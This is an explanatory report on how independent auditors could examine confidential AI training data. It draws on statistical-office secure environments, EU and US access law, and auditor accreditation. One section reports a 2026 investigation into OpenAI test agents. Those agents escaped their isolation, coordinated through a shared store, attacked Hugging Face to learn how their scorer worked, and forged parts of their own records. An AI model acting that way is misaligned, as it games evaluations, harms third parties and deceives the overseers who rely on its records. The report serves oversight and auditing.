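# Letting outside auditors examine AI training data that cannot be published

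## Why training data stays private and how secure research environments work

An audit of AI training data examines the material an AI model learned from. The auditor is a person or body independent of the developer, the company that trained the model. Developers rarely publish this material, so the auditor has to see it under controlled access. Health services and statistical offices have dealt with a similar problem for decades, with patient files and survey returns. They use secure research environments, which are controlled computing settings where approved people analyse confidential records that they may not take away. These are also called trusted research environments, secure data environments or safe havens. The custodian is whoever controls the data and the computers.

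### What training data consists of

A language model's training data is all the material used in the two stages of its training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text and code (and images, for some models). In post-training, the developer shapes the model's behaviour with example answers, people's ratings of answers, and practice tasks.

Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and pretraining collections now contain trillions of them. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a total of about 10.6 trillion, *Motif 3* (2026) 12.5 trillion, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) 23.8 trillion. The Beam report also breaks down what the model trained on: about 35% English web pages, about 35% computer code, 24% scientific and technical material, and 5% web pages in other languages.

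Beam's total includes repeats. The collection holds 13.7 trillion distinct tokens, and the model went through the code 2.3 times on average. The developers trained it on only 1.19 trillion of their 1.67 trillion multilingual tokens, so more than a quarter of that text was never used. An auditor who finds a file on a developer's disks therefore still has to check whether the model was trained on it. An auditor also can't read the whole collection, because one person reading 300 tokens a minute, day and night, would need about 87,000 years to read it once.

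According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, developers usually disclose when they stopped collecting training data, the number of tokens and the main sources, but not which collections they used or how they processed them. They can withhold the data even when they release the model for free. Motif 3's developers give a fairly open account, naming public datasets they used, including one family that supplies about 70% of the pretraining data, but they say their list is not exhaustive.

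Developers keep training data private for four main reasons. First, it contains personal data. A crawl of the web picks up names, home addresses and posts about illness or debt, and post-training data may include users' own conversations with a chatbot. Data protection law can limit what a developer may pass on, even where the original page was public. Second, the data may contain copyrighted books, newspapers and photographs that the developer is licensed to train on but not to redistribute, or has no licence to use at all. Third, the way a developer filters and mixes its data is a trade secret, because it affects how good the model is and rivals could copy it. Fourth, a crawl can bring in material that is illegal to possess or dangerous to spread, such as sexual images of children or instructions for making weapons.

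Most of these reasons for keeping training data private are also reasons for outsiders to examine it. A regulator might want to know whether the developer removed medical records, and a novelist might want to know whether her books were included. Someone comparing models would search for questions from published tests, since a model trained on the answers scores better than it should. Others would check how well the data covers a minority language, or look for text that an attacker planted to give the model a hidden behaviour.

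An auditor can answer few of these questions from summary figures. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining, gives one point each for disclosing the data's size, languages and subject areas, and accepts a size rounded to one significant figure. A developer could earn all three points without revealing whether the data includes a particular novel. A separate indicator is whether any third party has direct access to the data, and a secure research environment is one way to provide that access.

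### One project at a statistical office

The Office for National Statistics (ONS), the UK's statistical office, runs a research environment called the Secure Research Service. The ONS counted 868 current projects there in July 2026. ADR UK, which helps fund the service, reports in *Office for National Statistics (ONS)* that more than 6,000 people are accredited to use it and about 1,900 are active at any time.

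One of the projects concerned Sure Start, a programme of local centres in England that from 1999 offered health, childcare and parenting services to families with children under five. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, a research institute in London, wanted to know whether the centres had helped children later at school. It needed records of where each child lived at age five and how they did in exams up to age 16. The National Pupil Database holds these records for every pupil in England's state schools. Until May 2018 the Department for Education sent researchers copies of such data, which the institute kept on its own servers, according to *National Pupil Database*, the institute's notice for people whose records it uses. For new projects since then, its researchers have had to access the data where it is held.

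Researchers must first submit an application. According to the notes in the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Project Accreditation Example Application* (2021), they must set out their questions and methods, list every dataset and year they need, explain why public or aggregate figures would not do, and say how the work will benefit the public. Staff at the Office for National Statistics (ONS) check that the project is feasible, an ethics team assesses it, and the data owner must agree to it. The UK Statistics Authority, which oversees official statistics, then accredits the project. Researchers must also be accredited themselves, and for pupil data the Department for Education checks their criminal records. In the year to September 2026, according to ONS figures, the median application took 50 working days to approve, and the median approved project waited another 17 for its data.

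ONS staff then set up a project space that holds only the approved datasets, with names removed. Researchers have to ask before they bring in a file from outside or take out a result. Both pass through a single controlled point, which many environments call the airlock.

Researchers can use the most sensitive data only in a guarded room, either on Office for National Statistics (ONS) premises or in one of the SafePods, which are small secure cabins located mainly in universities. They can connect to other datasets from an approved office or from home. If a project combines several datasets, the strictest access rules among them apply to the whole project. The ONS forbids access from outside the UK, bans phones except for receiving login codes, and monitors all use continuously.

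Inside the secure environment, Carneiro, Cattan and Ridpath (2024), in *The short- and medium-term impacts of Sure Start on educational outcomes*, linked the pupil records to the centres' opening dates and locations. Within each neighbourhood, they compared children born too early to use a centre with those born later, then subtracted the change over the same years in neighbourhoods that had no centre within 2.5 kilometres. They wanted to take away averages and estimates.

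ONS staff had to clear those first. Under the Department for Education's *Statistical Disclosure Control Policy for DfE data* (2026), counts of fewer than ten people cannot leave by default, though a researcher can argue for an exception. Tables, charts, reports and code may leave after the check, but trained machine learning models may not. In its final report, the Institute for Fiscal Studies estimated that living near a centre raised the share of children who reached the usual benchmark in their exams at 16 by 0.9 percentage points, or about 2%. The report included that figure and many others without any pupil's record leaving the service.

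The researchers could still correct their work while the data stayed secret. In 2024 Carneiro and colleagues reported that Sure Start cut the number of 16-year-olds with a formal plan for serious special needs by 9%. The final report, which used a revised method, found no effect on such plans. The main change was in how the researchers weighted the areas they compared.

### The Five Safes

The steps of the Sure Start project correspond to the Five Safes, a framework custodians use to plan access to confidential data. Green and Ritchie (2023), in *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework*, trace it to the beginning of 2003, when the ONS board considered a proposal for a research data centre. The proposal came with a four-part scheme covering projects, people, settings and outputs. By 2008 ONS had added a fifth part, data, so that the scheme could also describe files that ONS published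 openly. The name dates from the early 2010s, which may be why the UK Data Service says the whole framework began in that decade.

| Element | The custodian's question | In the Secure Research Service |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this an appropriate use of the data? | Reviewers weigh the purpose, methods and public benefit |
| Safe people | How far can we trust the users? | Researchers train and obtain accreditation |
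| Safe settings | How well does the environment protect the data? | Approved rooms and connections, with monitoring |
| Safe data | Is the level of detail appropriate? | Staff remove names and supply only what the project needs |
| Safe outputs | Could the results breach confidentiality? | Staff check results before release |

*The Five Safes as a Privacy Context* (Bailie and Gong, 2025) reduces the design of a secure research environment to two flows of information. Detailed data goes to a few approved people, and the results of their work later go to the public. The data's custodian controls both flows.

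A data custodian can apply these controls more or less strictly. Green and Ritchie treat the five elements as scales and compare different versions of the same dataset. If the custodian puts the data on the internet, it cannot control who uses the data or for what, so all the protection has to come from anonymisation. In a secure facility, the custodian can leave in nearly all the detail because the other four controls are strong.

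Training data doesn't fit this scheme well. UK LLC's *The Five Safes Framework*, which sets the rules for a British health research environment, excludes free-text fields because they could include personal details. A language model's training data is mostly free text, so removing it would leave an auditor little to examine. Green and Ritchie allow for cases where the level of detail in the data is fixed in advance and the other controls have to adjust. An audit of training data is such a case, so most of the protection has to come from the people, the setting and the checks on outputs.

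In *Not fit for Purpose*, Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts (2020) object that the framework has no objective standard for what is safe. It gives no preference to strong technical protection, such as cryptography or differential privacy (adding random noise to published figures so that they reveal very little about any one person). An organisation can therefore declare its data safe even when the people in it are easy to identify. They also think the framework treats risk as fixed, although each new dataset that others publish may make old records easier to identify.

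Culnane and colleagues, who call the framework a "house of cards", also criticise the idea that a custodian can strengthen one control to make up for a weaker one. A dishonest researcher can describe a harmless project and then do something else, or record the screen of a remote connection, so one failure in vetting can also defeat the controls on the project and the setting.

Ritchie had earlier co-written the first detailed guide to the Five Safes, and the 2023 paper includes a reply to the critics. Green and Ritchie argue that "safe" was never an absolute standard and that critics who treat it as one are attacking a straw man. No meaningful unit exists for measuring any of the five elements, or all of them together, so a numerical standard would be spurious. The framework is "an empty structure, by design", which helps people order their decisions but leaves the decisions to them. They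 admit that a careless plan can follow it exactly, and they call it meaningless for an organisation to describe itself as "Five Safes compliant", as one UK government organisation does.

Green and Ritchie also insist that the five elements depend on one another. If so, a custodian cannot count on a locked room to make up for poor vetting. That is much of what Culnane and colleagues argued, though Green and Ritchie don't seem to notice the concession. Both sides agree that the framework sets no standard, but they disagree about whether this is a fault. In Britain, the requirements come instead from the Digital Economy Act 2017 and the accreditation that the UK Statistics Authority runs under it. An AI developer that advertised a "Five Safes" facility for auditors would be telling the public which subjects it had considered, but not how well it had dealt with them.

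### When the custodian is under examination

The custodian asks all five questions about the researcher, because in official statistics the custodian is trusted and the researcher is the risk. The Institute for Fiscal Studies had no reason to fear that ONS would give it false exam results. The staff who checked its tables were looking for identifiable children, regardless of what the tables implied about government policy.

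In an audit of a developer, the custodian of the data is also the party being audited. If the developer took the place of ONS and kept the same procedure, it would approve projects and vet auditors, so it could turn down awkward projects and find fault with the most capable auditors. It would also supply the data, and nothing in the procedure would stop it from leaving out a folder or handing over a cleaner version than the one used to train the model. It could monitor the auditors' searches as they happened. Its staff would check the outputs, and might withhold a table of how many pirated books the collection contains on the ground that it was a trade secret.

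Auditors still pose a risk. They may be careless with personal data or later work for a competitor, and leaked medical files and training recipes are both hard to take back. Safeguards therefore have to protect both sides. The developer needs assurance that nothing confidential leaves except what both sides have agreed to release. The auditor needs assurance that the data is genuine and complete, that the computers actually run the analysis on it, and that the developer cannot suppress the result.

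Official statistics has a mild version of the same conflict. Sure Start was a government programme, and the government department that owns the pupil data also vets applications to use it. But ONS runs the computers and checks the outputs, and the UK Statistics Authority accredits projects. An audit of a developer could divide the work similarly, with an outside body approving the project, hosting the data or deciding what may be released.

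## Setting the audit's questions and securing the right to look

An audit usually starts with a worry, for example that a chatbot learned from stolen books or patients' records. An auditor can't test that directly, because "stolen" is a legal conclusion and "patients' records" could mean anything from a hospital database to a forum post about back pain. The auditor first has to restate the worry as a claim about the data that a search or a count could disprove. The wording of that claim determines how much access the auditor needs to request from the developer, a court or a regulator.

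### Five types of question

Most questions about training data belong to one of five types.

| Type of statement | Example | Least access that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| A given item is present | The pretraining data contains a particular novel | The custodian searches for text the auditor supplies and shows the auditor any match |
| A kind of item occurs at a given rate | At least one web page in 10,000 gives a named person's medical condition | A random sample that the auditor draws and can read |
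| A kind of item is absent | No image matches a child-protection body's list of known abuse images | A program that checks every image and returns only a count |
| The data came from stated sources | Every book came from a publisher on the developer's list | Download logs, purchase records and licences, plus a sample of books to trace back to them |
| The developer applied a filter as described | The developer removed every page that its filter scored above 0.8 for abusive language | The filter and its settings, which the custodian runs over the final data |

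Each statement also has to name the exact dataset, since developers keep files they never train on, and define what counts as a match. Reviews and fan sites quote popular novels, so a search for single sentences would find almost any bestseller, even if the dataset doesn't contain the book itself. The auditor might instead count the novel as present only if at least half of its 50-word passages turn up. Both sides should agree on the definition before anyone looks at the data, or they will argue about it once they know the result.

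Showing that something is absent from a collection is much harder than showing that it is present, which takes only one match. Suppose that 1,000 documents in a collection of a billion are patients' letters. A random sample of 10,000 documents would have about a 99% chance of containing none. To show absence, the auditor therefore has to check the whole collection with a method that recognises the item. No method recognises every abusive image, so the example in the table is limited to images on a list.

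An auditor can learn little about where a file came from by reading its text. A licensed e-book and a copy from a pirate library can be identical word for word, so the auditor needs the developer's records of where each file came from. Because the developer wrote those records, the auditor should also trace the sources of some books independently.

An auditor can easily check whether the developer applied the filter as described by running it again over the final data. If the developer did, the second run should remove nothing. To find what the filter removed by mistake, such as medical advice or text in a minority dialect, the auditor also needs the discarded pages. The auditor would have to read a sample of the remaining pages to estimate whether the filter catches most abusive ones.

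More access doesn't always help an auditor. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested this for audits of models' behaviour. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied the networks' size, how many queries they could make and how much of a model's inner workings they could see. For estimating how differently a model treated two groups, more queries and a larger network helped more than seeing the model's inner workings. In another test, the developer sometimes passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another, and seeing the inner workings was decisive.

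Goyal and colleagues conclude that an auditor who is refused one resource can sometimes bargain for more of another. They did not test access to training data, but access mattered most in the test where the developer might be cheating, and an auditor of training data must also allow for cheating.

### Who can get access, and by what right

An auditor can get access to training data in three ways: the developer agrees to it, a court orders it, or a regulator uses its legal powers.

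Anyone can ask a developer for a voluntary agreement, but the developer can refuse. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that developers who do open non-public information to outsiders usually sign one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also strongly influence the audit's timing, its scope and what is made public.

Courts can order companies to disclose training data. In a US civil case, each side can demand documents and electronic files that are relevant to a claim and proportionate to the needs of the case, and copyright plaintiffs have inspected OpenAI's training data on this basis. But only people with an active lawsuit, and their lawyers and experts, can use this route. They can pursue only questions that bear on their claims, and a protective order usually stops them from publishing what they see.

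Regulators in the European Union have two powers that clearly cover training data. The older one comes from Article 58 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018. It lets a data protection authority obtain access to all the personal data a company handles and any other information the authority needs for its work. A crawl of the web is full of personal data, so this power covers much of what a language model is trained on, but the authority can use it only for questions about data protection.

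The other is Article 74 of the EU AI Act. National market surveillance authorities, which police product safety, can demand full access to the training, validation and testing datasets of a "high-risk" AI system, as far as their tasks require, and can ask for that access to be remote. High-risk systems are mainly those that have listed uses, such as screening job applicants or scoring borrowers, or that serve as safety parts in regulated products. A general chatbot doesn't count as high-risk just because it is powerful. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties on high-risk systems until, at the latest, December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products. Until those duties apply, an authority has little reason to use its access.

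For general-purpose models, including the large language models behind chatbots, the relevant provisions are Articles 91 and 92, which the Commission has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, it can demand the technical documentation that developers must keep and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The documentation must describe the type and origin of the training data and how the developer cleaned and filtered it.

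If that isn't enough, or if the Commission suspects a serious risk across the EU, its AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this and can request access to the model, including its source code. The two articles clearly entitle the Commission to a description of the data, but neither mentions training datasets. The Commission could argue that "additional information" includes them, and a developer would probably contest that.

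Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets academics and others vetted by a national regulator request data from very large online platforms and search engines, which are those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025. The research must concern systemic risks, such as harm to elections or to children, and the company can object that the data would expose trade secrets. The Act's preamble lists training data for recommendation and moderation systems among the data regulators may demand, but it is less certain that researchers can demand it too. They cannot use Article 40 to get a developer's pretraining data unless the Commission has designated one of the developer's services as a very large platform or search engine and the data bears on that service's risks.

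Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires annual independent audits of large developers of frontier AI, the most capable systems. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first US state law to do so. The audits start in 2028 and concern safety, so an auditor would probably see training data only where a developer's safety claims depend on it.

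None of these laws gives an outside auditor a general right to examine a language model's training data. The auditor needs the developer's consent unless a regulator appoints them or a court admits them as an expert.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

An investigation in the summer of 2026 relied on that kind of consent. Outside investigators studied a very large confidential dataset on its owner's premises, though it contained records of what AI agents had done rather than training data.

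In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could hack. Each agent (a model that acts on a computer by itself) has to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a string of characters. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken that way. Agents stuck on impossible tasks began leaving each other messages in a shared software store, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked.

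Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible. AI executives soon called for more details. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was conducting a thorough review with external advisers and would publish a technical report. On 29 July OpenAI (2026) added that METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, would assess the models' behaviour and publish the terms of their engagement.

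Two METR researchers and one from Redwood did the work, over six days at OpenAI's offices. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were they in internal use or only under test?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents have?
3. What were their key actions, in order?
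4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they actively conceal what they did?
6. Did they collaborate significantly, and how?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute to their behaviour?

The first six questions resemble ones METR had published the day before as a model for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement left out three other topics on METR's list: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, and the company's own investigation and planned fixes.

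The question about training was the one most likely to lead to training data. After the breach, METR urged independent investigations into the root causes of such misbehaviour, according to the news site The Decoder. OpenAI studied the matter itself instead. Its report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), states that complex cheating and unauthorised communication both became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. The outside investigators did not check this finding. They saw the report only when it was published, and confirming its claims was outside their scope.

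OpenAI also chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose the first because a model gained administrator access to the software store for the first time that day, and the last because that was when the agents made their final meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Agents had been using improvised message boards in training since May, and they continued to break into OpenAI's own systems until 19 July, but both were out of scope. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives a narrower window of 7 to 13 July, the period nearly all the records came from.

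The investigators could request datasets but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They had planned a two-day visit and began with about 80 transcripts, each a complete record of an agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI added about 200 more during the visit and handed over the full message board late on the final day. Its staff had picked the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. In their first draft, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions.

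The auditors proposed a broader set of data, but said they could go ahead without it if the report described the gaps. OpenAI chose to go ahead without it, because assembling the data would take much longer, and invited them back for two more days. On that visit they tested how complete their transcripts were by drawing 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they could find the author of only three. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

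OpenAI then invited the investigators back a third time and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. It had selected the transcripts with a simple search for the message board's name. When the investigators repeated their test, they traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that wrote them and identified the likely agent behind six more.

With the fuller data, the investigators discovered on their third visit that some agents had forged parts of their own records, making a command appear to return output it had not returned. They found this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, and had missed it on both earlier visits. The forgery bears directly on the fifth question, about concealment.

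The transcripts were often millions of tokens long, so the investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents. OpenAI gave them free use of its model GPT-5.6 Sol, worth roughly $400,000 by their estimate. About 5% of the agents in the attack had been running on that model. The analysis agents overlooked data, invented differences between datasets and tended to favor the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators noticed no lies, but were not confident they would have caught any. *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) also reports the concern that relying on these agents weakened the investigation.

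They could not question the main model behind the attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the public report except the general scope and terms. The investigators' private report quoted the agents' reasoning word for word more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 such quotations in the public version, citing intellectual property. The investigators had to paraphrase or cut the rest. OpenAI also removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. In return, the investigators could state at the top of the report whether anything important was missing. They wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where the report noted it.

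The answer to the second question, about prompts, is brief. The investigators describe the instructions in general terms, and Forlini notes that OpenAI's own report doesn't include the prompt.

METR took no payment, but its staff knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. They write that this affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

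METR thinks the exercise "sets an excellent precedent" and praises OpenAI for sharing so much during a busy period, but Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, call the limits of the investigation "terrifying". The investigators had to rely entirely on OpenAI's goodwill. Goyal and colleagues point out that the breach did not even trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53, which defines a critical safety incident narrowly and excludes what a model does during an evaluation.

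That goodwill improved the data, because the investigators could measure what was missing and OpenAI agreed to supply it, but the list of questions never grew. As a result, the public has an outside account of what the agents did, but only OpenAI's account of how training made them likely to do it.

### The terms of an access agreement

Brundage and colleagues had proposed stronger terms in January 2026. Auditors would have "deep, secure access" to non-public information, including the inner workings of models, training processes, governance records and interviews with staff. The depth would depend on the audit's scope and how much confidence people needed in the result. For security, a developer could show the most sensitive parts to only some of the auditors, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. It could also have an AI system summarise or analyse material too sensitive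 to share. The Hugging Face investigation is a warning about this second method, because even there the investigators could open the transcripts and check some of the AI's work, which auditors could not do with material withheld from them.

Brundage and colleagues also propose four levels of assurance. At the first, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second requires more access and less trust in the company's word, and they want the leading developers to reach it soon. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any deception large enough to matter. They think the top two levels are not yet feasible. An auditor who sees only the training data that a developer has selected would be near the bottom of this scale, however long they study it.

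An agreement for an audit of training data has to settle at least seven matters.

**Scope.** The agreement should list the statements being tested and identify the exact datasets. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to adjust the scope as issues emerge, and to set their own criteria instead of using the ones the company prefers. Developers will worry that this lets auditors look for trade secrets. As a compromise, the agreement could allow any follow-up that bears on an agreed question, and let the auditor publish a list of the questions the developer refused.

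The time allowed for the audit should start when the auditor has the complete data. Otherwise a developer can, intentionally or not, use up most of a short visit by delivering files slowly.

**Tools.** The auditor needs to know in advance which software they can bring and how much computing power they will have. OpenAI let the Hugging Face investigators process 40 million tokens a minute at first and eventually 400 million. An AI model reading a collection of 10 trillion tokens once would need almost six months at the first rate and more than 17 days at the second. An auditor should also be able to use at least one tool that the developer did not build.

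An auditor paid by the developer has a reason to please it, but few outsiders could afford $400,000 of computing for six days' work. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties, and they call for new payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. The agreement should also state who pays if the work runs over, because a developer that can cut off the computing can end the audit.

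The agreement should name the person or body that checks the audit's results before the auditor can take them away, list the permitted reasons for withholding a result, and set a deadline for the check. "Any non-public information" is too broad a reason, because almost every finding from an audit of training data would be non-public until the auditor published it.

The auditor should at least be free to publish the questions, a plain answer to each, what access they had, and a note of anything the developer removed. Brundage and colleagues accept redacted public reports as long as the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, receive the full version. They would also let the developer correct factual errors, but not unduly influence the conclusions.

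The Hugging Face investigators and OpenAI negotiated over wording. Where they could not agree, the fallback was the statement at the top of the report, which tells readers whether something important is missing but doesn't get the information released. An agreement could name an outside arbiter to review the disputed passage and decide, within a set number of days, whether it can stay.

OpenAI has since adopted standing rules for some of these matters. In November 2026 it began a pilot in which four outside organisations (METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce) work inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules for scoping, a secure on-site environment, conflicts of interest, publication and dispute resolution. The assessors are to evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models, so an auditor with questions about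 training data would still have to negotiate separately.

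## Accrediting the auditors and approving the project

Before an auditor sees the data, someone has to decide whether to trust them with it and whether the audit is worth doing. Statistical offices do this through accreditation, the formal approval of a person, organisation or project to work with confidential data. Britain's statutory scheme relies mainly on training, while the US federal system relies more on background checks and the threat of prison.

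### The British scheme

The Digital Economy Act 2017 lets public authorities share records for research once people's identities have been removed. The researcher, the project and the organisation that prepares or hosts the data all need accreditation. By July 2026, the UK Statistics Authority had counted more than 6,400 accredited researchers, 12 hosting environments and nearly 1,300 projects.

Researchers first have to show they can do the work. ONS requires either a degree at lower second class or above, with a substantial share of mathematics or statistics, or at least three years of quantitative research experience. Someone with neither can apply for provisional accreditation if a fully accredited researcher in their organisation agrees to supervise all their projects and take responsibility for any breach. The requirement keeps out people who would misread the data, but it doesn't assess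 an applicant's motives.

Applicants then take a free course, Safe Researcher Training, and sit a test. According to its website, Felix Ritchie designed the course in 2017 for ONS, and three organisations now teach it from the same materials. It covers data security, personal responsibility, the Five Safes and statistical disclosure control (methods that keep published statistics from revealing facts about individuals). Someone who has taken the course is less likely to describe a single patient in an email or leave a screen in view of a visitor. But someone who intends to misuse the data can also pass the test, and will have learned what the output checkers look for.

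The researcher also accepts a declaration to protect the data. For ONS data it supplies, the UK Data Service also asks the researcher's organisation to sign an agreement, and its guide *Apply to access ONS data* suggests the head of research contracts as a suitable signatory. Signatures give the employer a reason to supervise and make it hard for a researcher to claim ignorance after a leak, though they don't prevent one.

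Accreditation lasts five years, and researchers must pass the test again to renew it. Their names go on a public register unless they give the UK Statistics Authority a good reason to leave them off. The UK Statistics Authority's *Public Registers* (2026) describes a second register, which lists each project with its researchers, datasets and host environment. The registers show outsiders who has access and for which project, but not what anyone did with the data.

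The last safeguard is criminal law. A researcher who knowingly or recklessly breaks the rules by disclosing information that identifies a person or a company faces up to two years in prison. The Digital Economy Act 2017 makes exceptions for journalism in the public interest and for whistleblowing that employment law protects. Neither exception applies to tax records, and prosecutors in those cases don't have to prove knowledge or recklessness. To avoid conviction, the accused must prove they reasonably believed that the disclosure was lawful or that the information was already public. Penalties deter only people who think someone could trace the leak to them, and they can't undo a disclosure.

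Each project needs its own approval. The Research Accreditation Panel, which oversees the scheme, looks for public benefit, analytical merit, feasibility, adequate privacy protection and a completed ethical review. Its terms of reference, in the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel* (2026), require an independent chair, at least six independent senior researchers, at least three representatives of government bodies that provide data, and one representative of the National Statistician, who heads the statistical service. Members must declare outside interests and step aside when these conflict with a decision.

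The panel publishes a summary of the applications it rejects, with its reasons. Applicants can appeal only over procedure, and the panel's chair sits on the appeal. This is a poor arrangement when the complaint is about the chair.

The UK Statistics Authority reports that panel review took an average of 1.75 working days in 2025, down from 19 in 2021, largely because the panel's secretariat now approves simple, low-risk projects itself. These projects made up 55% of the total and took 0.63 days on average, while those that went to panel members took 3.1. Applications to the Secure Research Service still take a median of 50 working days, so most of the wait probably comes from the hosting environment's checks, ethics review and the data owners.

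Reviewers can reject a pointless study or a request for far more data than the question needs. But they judge a written plan and cannot know whether the applicant intends to follow it.

### Sworn status in the United States

Researchers who use the US Census Bureau's confidential records mostly do so in Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, secure rooms found mainly on university campuses and in Federal Reserve Banks. They must first obtain Special Sworn Status, which binds them to the same secrecy law as the bureau's employees.

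The U.S. Census Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process* describes the vetting. Applicants give their fingerprints, list their past addresses, jobs and foreign travel, and attend an interview. A defence agency that specialises in background checks does the final review. All applicants, including US citizens, must have lived in the US for 36 of the past 60 months and belong to a US institution.

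The bureau takes up to 12 weeks to decide on a project. Applicants can send in their background paperwork once it approves the project, and the bureau tells them to allow at least three to four months for that stage. A newcomer could easily wait half a year, or longer if another agency that supplied some of the data wants its own review.

According to the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers' *The Researcher Handbook* (2026), researchers take an oath that binds them for life, and anyone who breaks it faces a fine of up to $250,000, up to five years in prison, or both.

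| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Background check | None in the standard steps, though some data owners add one | Fingerprints, personal history and interview |
| Training | Course and test, with a new test every five years | Security training every year |
| What the project must offer | Public benefit | A statistical purpose and a benefit to the Census Bureau |
| Longest prison sentence | Two years | Five years |

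A background investigation can turn up an old conviction or an undisclosed foreign employer, but it can't reveal the intentions of someone with a clean record. It also covers only the person who went through it. Researchers at the US centers are not allowed to lend a badge or password, or even to let in a colleague who forgot theirs. UK Biobank, a large British health study, has had trouble with borrowed credentials.

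Several of the bureau's requirements would rule out an audit of a developer. Each project must benefit the bureau in at least one of 13 listed ways, and nobody may use the data for regulation or enforcement. Nobody has a right to sworn status, however well qualified. But the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers also list as eligible people whom federal law requires to audit, inspect or investigate the bureau itself. This group is much closer to AI auditors, and its members have a legal duty to do their work whether or not the bureau expects to benefit.

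### Qualifications for an AI auditor

Neither country's published criteria require researchers to be independent of the body that supplies the data, but that should be the first requirement for anyone auditing a developer.

Brundage and colleagues set out detailed rules for auditor independence. A lead auditor should own no shares in the company under audit, and everyone else on the team should disclose any they own. People who move between a developer and an auditing firm should wait out a cooling-off period. The auditing firm should keep its audits separate from any consulting work and avoid depending heavily on one client. Other fields usually limit the fees from one client to 10% or 15% of a firm's annual total, but there are so few leading AI developers that they suspect the limit would have to be higher.

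Strict rules would also exclude many of the people who understand the data best, because many of them are current or former employees who hold shares. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees do a narrow technical task under someone else's lead. This exception seems reasonable for training data, because a former engineer may be the only person on the team who knows where a company keeps its discarded files, though someone else should decide whether those files matter.

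Developers will worry just as much about an auditor's links to their rivals. Merging companies sometimes use "clean teams", whose members see the other side's confidential information but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict. Similarly, an audit agreement could set a fixed period during which anyone who has seen how a developer filters and mixes its data may not do that work for a competitor.

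Auditors' fees should never depend on what they find. Brundage and colleagues also point out that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused trouble in other industries, and they wanted progress on new payment models by the end of 2026. All large developers could, for instance, pay into a fund that an outside body would use to hire auditors. The developer's own charges should be limited too. British public authorities, for example, may charge researchers for preparing data, but no more than the work costs.

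Technical competence is harder to define here than in official statistics. A statistics degree doesn't show that someone can search trillions of tokens, and a good engineer may not recognise a pirated textbook or an insult in Amharic. Brundage and colleagues expect auditing firms to bring in specialists, while a lead auditor answers for the whole result. Britain's provisional accreditation would suit these specialists because a librarian or a linguist could work on one part of the audit under an accredited supervisor.

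Security vetting can make an auditor's nationality matter. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), citing Ziosi and others, says that government AI safety institutes may be able to run evaluations that need deep access and security clearance only on models developed in their own jurisdiction. If the US applied its residency rule for census data to audits of its AI developers, it would exclude most of the world's potential auditors, including nearly everyone in the countries whose languages developers cover worst. Full clearance makes sense for an auditor who will read instructions for making weapons, but it is excessive for one who will only receive counts of web pages by language.

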